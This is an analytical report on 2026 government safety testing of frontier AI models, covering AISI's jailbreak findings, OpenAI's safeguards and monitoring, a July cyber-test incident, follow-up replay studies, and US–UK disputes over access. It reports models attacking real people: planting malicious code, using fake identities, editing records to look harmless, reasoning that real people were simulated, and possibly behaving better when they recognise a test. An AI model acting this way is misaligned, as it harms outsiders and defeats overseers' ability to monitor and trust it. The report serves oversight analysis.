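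A repair helps less when many other attacks remain. If a hypothetical system had 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and testers fixed five, an attacker searching at random would need about 5% longer to find one. If there were only ten to begin with, fixing five would double the search time. Nobody can count the undiscovered jailbreaks, but if repairs were using up a small supply, each round of testing should take noticeably longer than the one before. AISI's success in every round, often within hours, suggests that many remained. However, OpenAI didn't publish how long each round took, so the search may have been getting slower.

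Blocking individual attacks is still worthwhile. It stops anyone who already knows the method from using it, and developers can add each attack to a permanent set of tests, as OpenAI does. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that a defence against a fixed set of known attacks isn't robust enough for a frontier model.

GPT-5.6 did bring one deeper change, which was to give Sol classifiers that read patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the patterns suggest something harmful is coming, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it. In principle, such a classifier is harder to fool with clever wording than one that only reads the text, but AISI's results show that the whole system could still be beaten.

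OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with new techniques to resist jailbreaks. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI chose the tests, and the figures count only the models' own refusals. But they suggest that Sol's outer safeguards had to block many requests that the model did not refuse. OpenAI does not say whether AISI's findings prompted the new training.

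Fixing weaknesses in a model's cybersecurity safeguards also hinders honest users, because a company's own security team and an attacker may ask for the same thing, such as a program that proves a flaw is real. OpenAI set Sol's safeguards to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and conceded that this would interfere with legitimate work. It therefore let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. A developer could presumably stop many more jailbreaks by refusing nearly all security work, but defenders would then lose the tool as well.

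### Whether the testing changed anything that mattered

On a harsh reading, AISI's testing did not make these models safer. AISI jailbroke both, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a fix that AISI had not verified, and GPT-5.6 while AISI still expected more jailbreaks of the same kind. A capable attacker who started work on launch day could reasonably expect to find a jailbreak.

OpenAI would answer that it never promised an unbreakable model. It thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". Each repair forces an attacker to look for something new. Other protections are meant to deal with the attackers who succeed. Systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations, reviews can lead to bans, and only vetted users can get the most sensitive help.

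This argument has some merit. AISI's testers had inside information, so an outsider should need longer than they did, and would have to avoid losing the account while experimenting. OpenAI also argues that serious attacks need a chain of successful steps. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in well-defended software and built parts of exploits, but never produced a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI concluded that the model was, for the time being, more useful for finding and fixing flaws than for exploiting them, and that defenders would benefit from having it early.

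The argument is weaker where it relies on the protections to back each other up. OpenAI reasons that real help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needed a fresh jailbreak for each would soon give up. Its monitoring system caught about 81% of harmful cyber material in a deliberately difficult test set. If each harmful exchange had an independent one-in-five chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of five in a row doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because a method that gets past the monitor once will probably work again. AISI found universal jailbreaks that worked on long tasks.

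Limited access has a similar problem. The public and the vetted professionals use the same underlying model, and the monitors help to enforce the difference in what each group can get from it. A member of the public who gets past the monitors may therefore obtain much of what OpenAI meant to reserve for professionals.

Account checks are more independent of the other defences. They probably work best against people who are still developing a jailbreak, because failed attempts trigger alerts. Someone who is given a finished method has less need to experiment, though OpenAI's wider search for suspicious patterns might still catch them. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its reviewers had banned every active red-teamer in a small test, but it gives no comparable figure for GPT-5.6.

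OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to AISI's findings, and an attacker with one of the reported methods would have been worse off in July than in June. How much the changes improved safety depends on how much longer an outsider needs to get past the safeguards and how often account reviews catch one, and OpenAI has published neither number. OpenAI's own standard is the time and effort an attack takes. The only public measurements by that standard are AISI's, which were six hours for GPT-5.5 and often a matter of hours for GPT-5.6.

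### Who decided to release

OpenAI itself decided to release both models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company then determined that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AISI's findings were part of the evidence, but release did not require its agreement.

Shakeel Hashim objected to this arrangement in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published the day after GPT-5.5's system card. He praised OpenAI for letting governments test its models, but argued that the testing is limited if testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. The public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. Hashim did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he accepted that the new safeguards might hold and that monitoring and bans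 added some protection. He objected that a private company was "grading its own homework", and thought the same would be true of Anthropic or any other developer that made the same choice.

Hashim combines two complaints that have different remedies. The failed verification was a practical problem that OpenAI could have solved without a new law, by sending AISI a working configuration and waiting for the result. The second complaint, that the company makes the final decision, would have remained even if AISI had confirmed the repair.

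OpenAI's later documents address some of Hashim's complaints, though the company did not write them as a reply. It gave AISI repeated rounds of testing for GPT-5.6, disclosed that AISI had succeeded in all of them, and committed to further testing after launch. This largely meets the first complaint. On the second, OpenAI took nearly the opposite position to Hashim. It accepted the US government's request for a limited preview as a short-term step, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

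The preview shows that a government can affect a release without legal power to stop it. For about two weeks, far fewer people could misuse GPT-5.6, and testers had more time. It's less clear how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI judged them sufficient "for the preview period" in June and for everyone in July. Over those weeks OpenAI repaired particular jailbreaks, but the monitoring system's score on the difficult cyber test set barely changed, from 81.6% to 80.6%. OpenAI did not say what result from AISI, if any, would have led it to wait longer.

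## The July 2026 UK cyber tests and models that recognise a test

On 25 July 2026, sixteen days after the general release of GPT-5.6, AISI began what it considered a routine cyber evaluation, meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. In the three days after the evaluation began, some of the models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs and reports no evidence of resulting harm.

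Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two actions came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

### What reached real people

Each model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions identified the networks that the models could attack and named several systems that they could not. AISI gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. But it did not tell the models which uses of the internet were allowed.

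In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project on GitHub and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. The maintainer rejected the submission, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

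GPT-5.6 Sol did less. It registered accounts with outside services and used a GitHub login token that another company's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup didn't work.

Sol's use of the token shows that the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way if earlier agents had left nothing for it to find.

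UK AISI's finding of no harm is credible because the worst attempts failed. But AISI concedes that some actions had a limited real-world effect and that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attack.

### How the test itself created risk

AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The activity had gone unnoticed since 25 July because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

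The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some models went outside that scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider that soon enough.

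Cyber evaluations are risky because the tester takes a very capable model, removes some of its safeguards and tells it to attack something. AISI points out that the public can't buy the models in this configuration. That is more reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol than about Mythos 5. iTnews noted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations, for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5.

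Private testers had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million found no further cases as serious. OpenAI reported another case at Irregular, a private testing company, in which a model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target.

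Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these incidents had different causes but one common failure: "they weren't being monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. The two views are compatible, because AISI had a good reason to test models under realistic conditions, but doing so didn't require leaving them unmonitored for three days.

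### Conduct that earlier tests had missed

Both models were already in use when AISI ran the evaluation, so any tests they had passed before release had not prevented this conduct. AISI had seen milder forms of it. A 21 July post in *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, though a model that cheats inside a closed test deceives only the tester. AISI had also studied whether four models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. It had never before seen a model target real people with social engineering, and had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend, might not need an explicit instruction against such behaviour.

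After the incident, AISI's researchers built a fully simulated version of the situation, and Mythos 5 attempted the same kind of attack in most runs. A simulation could therefore have revealed this behaviour without exposing strangers to it, but the researchers knew what to simulate only because of the incident.

### What AISI and the developers changed

Most of the completed work concerns investigation and containment. The table gives the position in late October 2026, or the latest earlier statement.

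| Measure | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Removing tampered material from GitHub and notifying affected users | AISI, with GitHub | Done by August |
| Ending open internet access as the standard for cyber tests | AISI | Done |
| Monitoring evaluations as they run | AISI | In use, with further work continuing |
| Searching past transcripts for similar conduct | AISI | About 40,000 scanned by August |
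| Checking that the intended route can solve each task | AISI | Promised in August |
| Independent review by METR | AISI | Under way |
| Searching 481 million transcripts for other incidents | Anthropic | Done by September |
| Assessing Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test | Anthropic | Published in October |
| Reviewing its rules for outside testing, including internet access, monitoring and reporting of incidents | OpenAI | Promised in August |
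| Convening public institutes, private testers and other developers on safer testing | OpenAI | Promised in August |

AISI changed its practice quickly. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in September, it simulated the whole environment so that none of the model's actions could affect anyone. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

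None of the measures in the table changes a model. AISI needed something like a retest to find out whether newer models would still behave this way.

### Replaying the incident

Six AISI researchers attempted one in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

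After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they reasonably found worrying. The result also suggests that an explicit prohibition prevents most attacks, so the lack of one in the July tests seems more important.

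Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file isn't evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all for concluding that the maintainer was fake. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

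Such reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor models. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

To see whether the problem went beyond one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party and, when it refrained, the main motive shown in its reasoning.

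| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
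| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, judging by these figures. GPT-5.5 also has a perfect score, but the reasons it gave suggest it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

### Two kinds of suspicion

During a test, a model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt, which makes the test overstate the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, and the test will then understate the danger.

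AISI looked for both suspicions in the models' written reasoning during the 100 challenges. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, which they were. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%. Astra's 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret. It may have attacked more freely because it recognised the simulation, although the researchers point out that the attacks still broke the rules of its task.

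Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it said 45% of the time that it was to test its conduct. Both rates were much higher for the newer Anthropic models.

Models from 2025 already showed a gap between what a model mentions and what it can work out. In AISI's sabotage tests, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could distinguish tests from real use. Counting spontaneous remarks can therefore badly underestimate how many tests a model could recognise. UK AISI also reported in April 2026 that, despite precautions, an agent in one of its sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running AI safely, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

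A model's reasoning can also suggest that a real situation is simulated. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model wrote that nothing was real. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

### Better conduct or better recognition

The later Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and were far more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Anthropic may have made its models behave better, or the models may have become better at recognising when they needed to behave well, and both explanations could be partly true. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the difference to better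 alignment.

Suppose that a newer model attacked in 60% of runs when it failed to recognise a test, the same rate as Mythos 5, and never attacked when it did recognise one. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall rate down to Opus 5's 1%. That is a high rate of recognition, so some real improvement in conduct is plausible. But recognition could still explain the whole difference, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

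The replays count against a purely favourable explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 challenges, but in the replayed incident both often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The comparison isn't exact, because the replays started each model partway through an attack, and preparing the next step counted as continuing. Still, a model that had firmly learned not to attack outsiders should have stopped. Opus 5.5 stopped in every replay. After reading its transcripts, the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

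OpenAI's figure of 0.76% suggests that models seldom suspect they are being checked while doing real work, although it covers only suspicions of a simulation, and OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a check might therefore do so in real use too, but too rarely for this to be more than a weak protection, so the distinction still matters.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

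Researchers could give the same model the same task many times, randomly adding or removing signs that the scenario is a test. If attacks became more common as the signs were removed, recognition of the test would explain much of the low attack rate. If attacks stayed rare while the model became less suspicious, better conduct would be the more likely explanation. Comparing runs in which a model happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't would give weaker evidence, because the runs may differ in other ways and the model may have suspected a test without writing that in its reasoning.

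This experiment needs simulations that a model can't easily recognise, and AISI is trying to make its own more realistic. That aim conflicts somewhat with what it learned in July. A fully simulated internet protects people outside the test, but Astra usually recognised the fabricated results. Using the real internet would avoid that problem, but AISI can no longer give models unrestricted access to it. A closed copy of real websites and software might be a compromise, though it would be expensive to build and keep up to date.

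Researchers with access to a model's internals could also look for the activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. They would have to check that they hadn't damaged something else, such as the model's understanding of the rules. Outside testers seldom get that access.

Training records would help as well, because they could show whether Anthropic had trained its later models on scenarios much like AISI's. If it had, their good scores might reflect practice at this particular exercise. AISI says it lacks the training information it would need to investigate such causes.

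The most direct evidence would come from counting how often a developer's agents exceed their instructions during long tasks for customers, and comparing the rates across models. Measuring rare violations would require a very large number of tasks, and a monitor that relied on a model's own justifications would miss some of them. But if Opus 5.5 exceeded its instructions much less often than Mythos 5 on comparable work with few signs of a test, test recognition could not easily explain the difference. Anthropic is in a much better position than AISI to collect this data.

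## The 2026 disputes over access and publication in the United States and Britain

In 2024, some developers were already failing to give the UK institute the early access they had promised. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of British MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit, and to report the developer's reasons.

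The leading American developers had agreed to testing, but in 2026 the US government restricted what its own testers could publish and, for some weeks, asked developers to keep new models from the British testers. The table matches the main events to the steps from finding a flaw to reducing a risk.

| 2026 | Event | Step affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access, which widens |
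| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Access, for models with advanced hacking abilities |
| June | CAISI stops publishing its model reviews | None directly, but outsiders can no longer follow repairs and retests |
| June | The Commerce Department forces two Anthropic models off the market | Repair, which comes before the models return |
| August | The White House completes a testing framework and keeps it private | Access, on terms that outsiders can't see |
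| September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by AISI | Access, and therefore every later step before release |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants US agencies to test first | Access, which AISI gets late or not at all |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed this | Access, which returns |

### CAISI's agreements and its silence

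The May agreements gave CAISI a formal route to most of the leading American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The agreements were much weaker on repairs. They supported "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could receive a finding and do nothing about it.

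The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website within days. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order the President was about to sign. CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies. The agreements remained in place, so CAISI kept its access. But CAISI can't easily tell officials at other agencies what a model can do if it can't attend meetings with them.

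The White House went further in June, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The stated reason was national security. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, added that testing would continue and the results would circulate inside government. In November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Scale AI, rather than the centre, published the DualChem chemistry questions in October.

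CAISI had also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Gold put the staff at roughly 30. The Associated Press gave the budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. These problems affect the second step, finding flaws, because a small team with no permanent leader will probably examine fewer models, and less thoroughly.

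### Executive Order 14409

The White House order of 2 June sets up a review of models under development. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, helps build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Its director decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they would include organisations that run critical infrastructure.

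The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, so the government gets access first. News reports often wrongly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The 30 days can reduce risk even if the developer does not change the model. A bank or a power company that gets a strong hacking model early can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals have anything as good. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs. This is a sensible use of early access, and its success depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in the time. It does not make the model itself harder to misuse, an aim the order barely addresses. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for developers to repair safeguards or for agencies to retest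 them.

The review is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers.

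### How voluntary the review is

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models, but it leaves existing legal powers intact. That same month, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw both. Gold reported that officials were worried about ways around the models' safeguards. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

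Here a government kept products off the market until their developer had changed them, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5. This was plainly a stronger way to get repairs made than an agreement. It is much harder to say whether the repairs were needed or worked. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and without a basis in technical fact, and the public has no test result, standard or retest to judge the dispute by.

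The episode probably made voluntary government requests harder for other developers to refuse, since they had just seen the government pull a rival's products. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed later in June, although Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on that release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

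Access that depends on this kind of pressure may be more reliable than access based on goodwill alone. But it is less predictable, because the pressure changes with the views of whoever is in office and developers can't look up what they have to do.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said in early August that they had finished on time. On 4 August, officials reviewed it with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Five weeks later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

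The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A few details have leaked. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review applies only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control. If so, it leaves out open-weight models, where testing before release arguably matters most because developers can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues more broadly that, from what has leaked, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core worries about AI safety.

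Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Gold found that even people within the AI companies were still confused about which types of model the government would review.

### AISI loses access and gets it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations by early September without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this decision had caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the British government. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to US organisations in the same way and AISI had still tested it, so the restriction did not explain why AISI was not given Mythos 5.1.

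The July incident might have contributed, since Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after it. A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment, but when it launched Mythos 5.1 it had said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners, which fits the request well.

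A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The first aim is reasonable if a new model can find flaws that nobody has yet repaired. Sharing the model with another tester also adds another place where something can go wrong. In July AISI had let models reach real people during a test, but the official didn't mention that incident.

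A tester that has to go second has less time. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. If US agencies use their full 30 days and AISI can't start until they finish on 1 October, AISI gets two weeks before the public release, while its deepest investigations can take several weeks. If the developer releases the model to everyone on 1 October, AISI gets no time before release. The two governments could avoid this by testing side by side, as they have done before. The American centre would also benefit, because it is much smaller than AISI.

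The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and includes Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again. The White House did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

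*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already withheld by 10 September, at least a month before the reversal.

AISI eventually tested Mythos 5.1 as one of the eight models in its simulated cyber challenges, but only after the period when a finding could have influenced what Anthropic released. Meanwhile, Anthropic published its own assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The improvement is large, but the 30% figure is still uncomfortable, and an outside assessment would have been useful at the time because the result came from the company that makes the model.

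The direct harm from this gap was probably small, because only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's generally available Fable 5.1 runs on the same underlying model, so a weakness AISI found in one might have mattered for the other.

The dispute did lasting damage to AISI's position. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They recommend that it do more work that depends less on early access, such as supporting British companies that test AI. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a developer with conflicting instructions from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, which can pull its products from the market everywhere, so a law would not fully protect AISI from a dispute like this one.

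In September President Trump also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If developers comply, the reports could help with the last step, lasting protection, by showing officials where safeguards had failed in real use.

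### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A secret test can still make a model safer. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent before the public heard about them. The repair didn't depend on publication, although the prospect of publicity may make some developers try harder. Under the 2026 order, the agency could likewise report classified findings to the developer's engineers.

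The government has the strongest case for withholding the test questions, because developers could train models on published ones, even by accident. Some questions might also describe weaknesses in real American networks. The government also has a fair case for withholding the exact threshold, since a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it.

The case for withholding the scores is weaker. A league table of hacking ability would show criminals which model to misuse and foreign spies which one to steal. But attackers already have much of this information, because OpenAI published AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, including how often each completed a simulated attack on a company. Where a result would reveal an unfixed flaw, the government could publish it after the flaw is fixed, as CAISI and AISI did in 2025.

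The framework is also secret, though an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing the rules of the process, such as how long agencies have and what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision. The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together make a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

People outside both the government and the companies lose most. A car buyer in the United States can look up how a car did in the government's crash tests, but a hospital choosing an AI system can't look up what CAISI found. A federal agency might get help through CAISI's agreement on procurement. Researchers can't check whether the benchmark measures what it should, and the public can't tell whether a developer has released a model with a known, unfixed flaw.

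Since June, therefore, developers have largely decided what the public learns about American government tests of their models. OpenAI has disclosed some awkward findings by AISI, but another company might not. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so publication by CAISI was always a practice that the White House could end with an instruction.

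Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that it has, but if the findings had been published, outsiders could at least compare them with what the developers said.

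### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

Such a mistake is plausible because AISI's short hacking tasks and its simulated networks gave rather different impressions of how far GPT-5.5 had advanced. If the NSA's benchmark relied too heavily on short tasks, a model that was unusually good at long attacks might fall below the threshold. The developer would then have no reason under the framework to offer early access, and no outsider would see the score and question it.

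Several points make the arrangement less alarming, though none of them would help to reveal an error. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about real cyber threats and has no product to sell. The order also requires its director to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The decision determines only which models the government asks to see early, so a wrong one would lose a chance to prepare but would not certify a dangerous model as safe.

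The Federation proposes outside assessors with security clearances. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra stage would take time and money, but it would let a second group of experts check the benchmark without publishing it. However, these centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

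The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing them would reveal little of use to an attacker and might have prevented some of the trouble with Britain. In August, Axios asked whether any foreign government would qualify. The White House declined to comment, the British government did not reply, and seven weeks later the question had become a diplomatic dispute.

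## Whether testing causes improvement: AI trend data and experiments in other fields

Developers have fixed flaws that government testers reported, but they might have made many of the same fixes anyway. Measuring the effect of government testing requires knowing how safe the systems would be without it.

AISI's data on how safeguards changed during its first two years of testing come closest to showing whether testing makes AI safer. Economists have better evidence from factories, polluting plants and restaurants, where they could compare inspected firms with similar uninspected ones.

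### AISI's trend data

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models. AISI had previously shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. AISI had listed no second edition on its blog by late November 2026.

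One comparison in the report suggests a large improvement. AISI compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours of expert work, which AISI reports as about 40 times as long. Both tests covered only requests for help with biological misuse.

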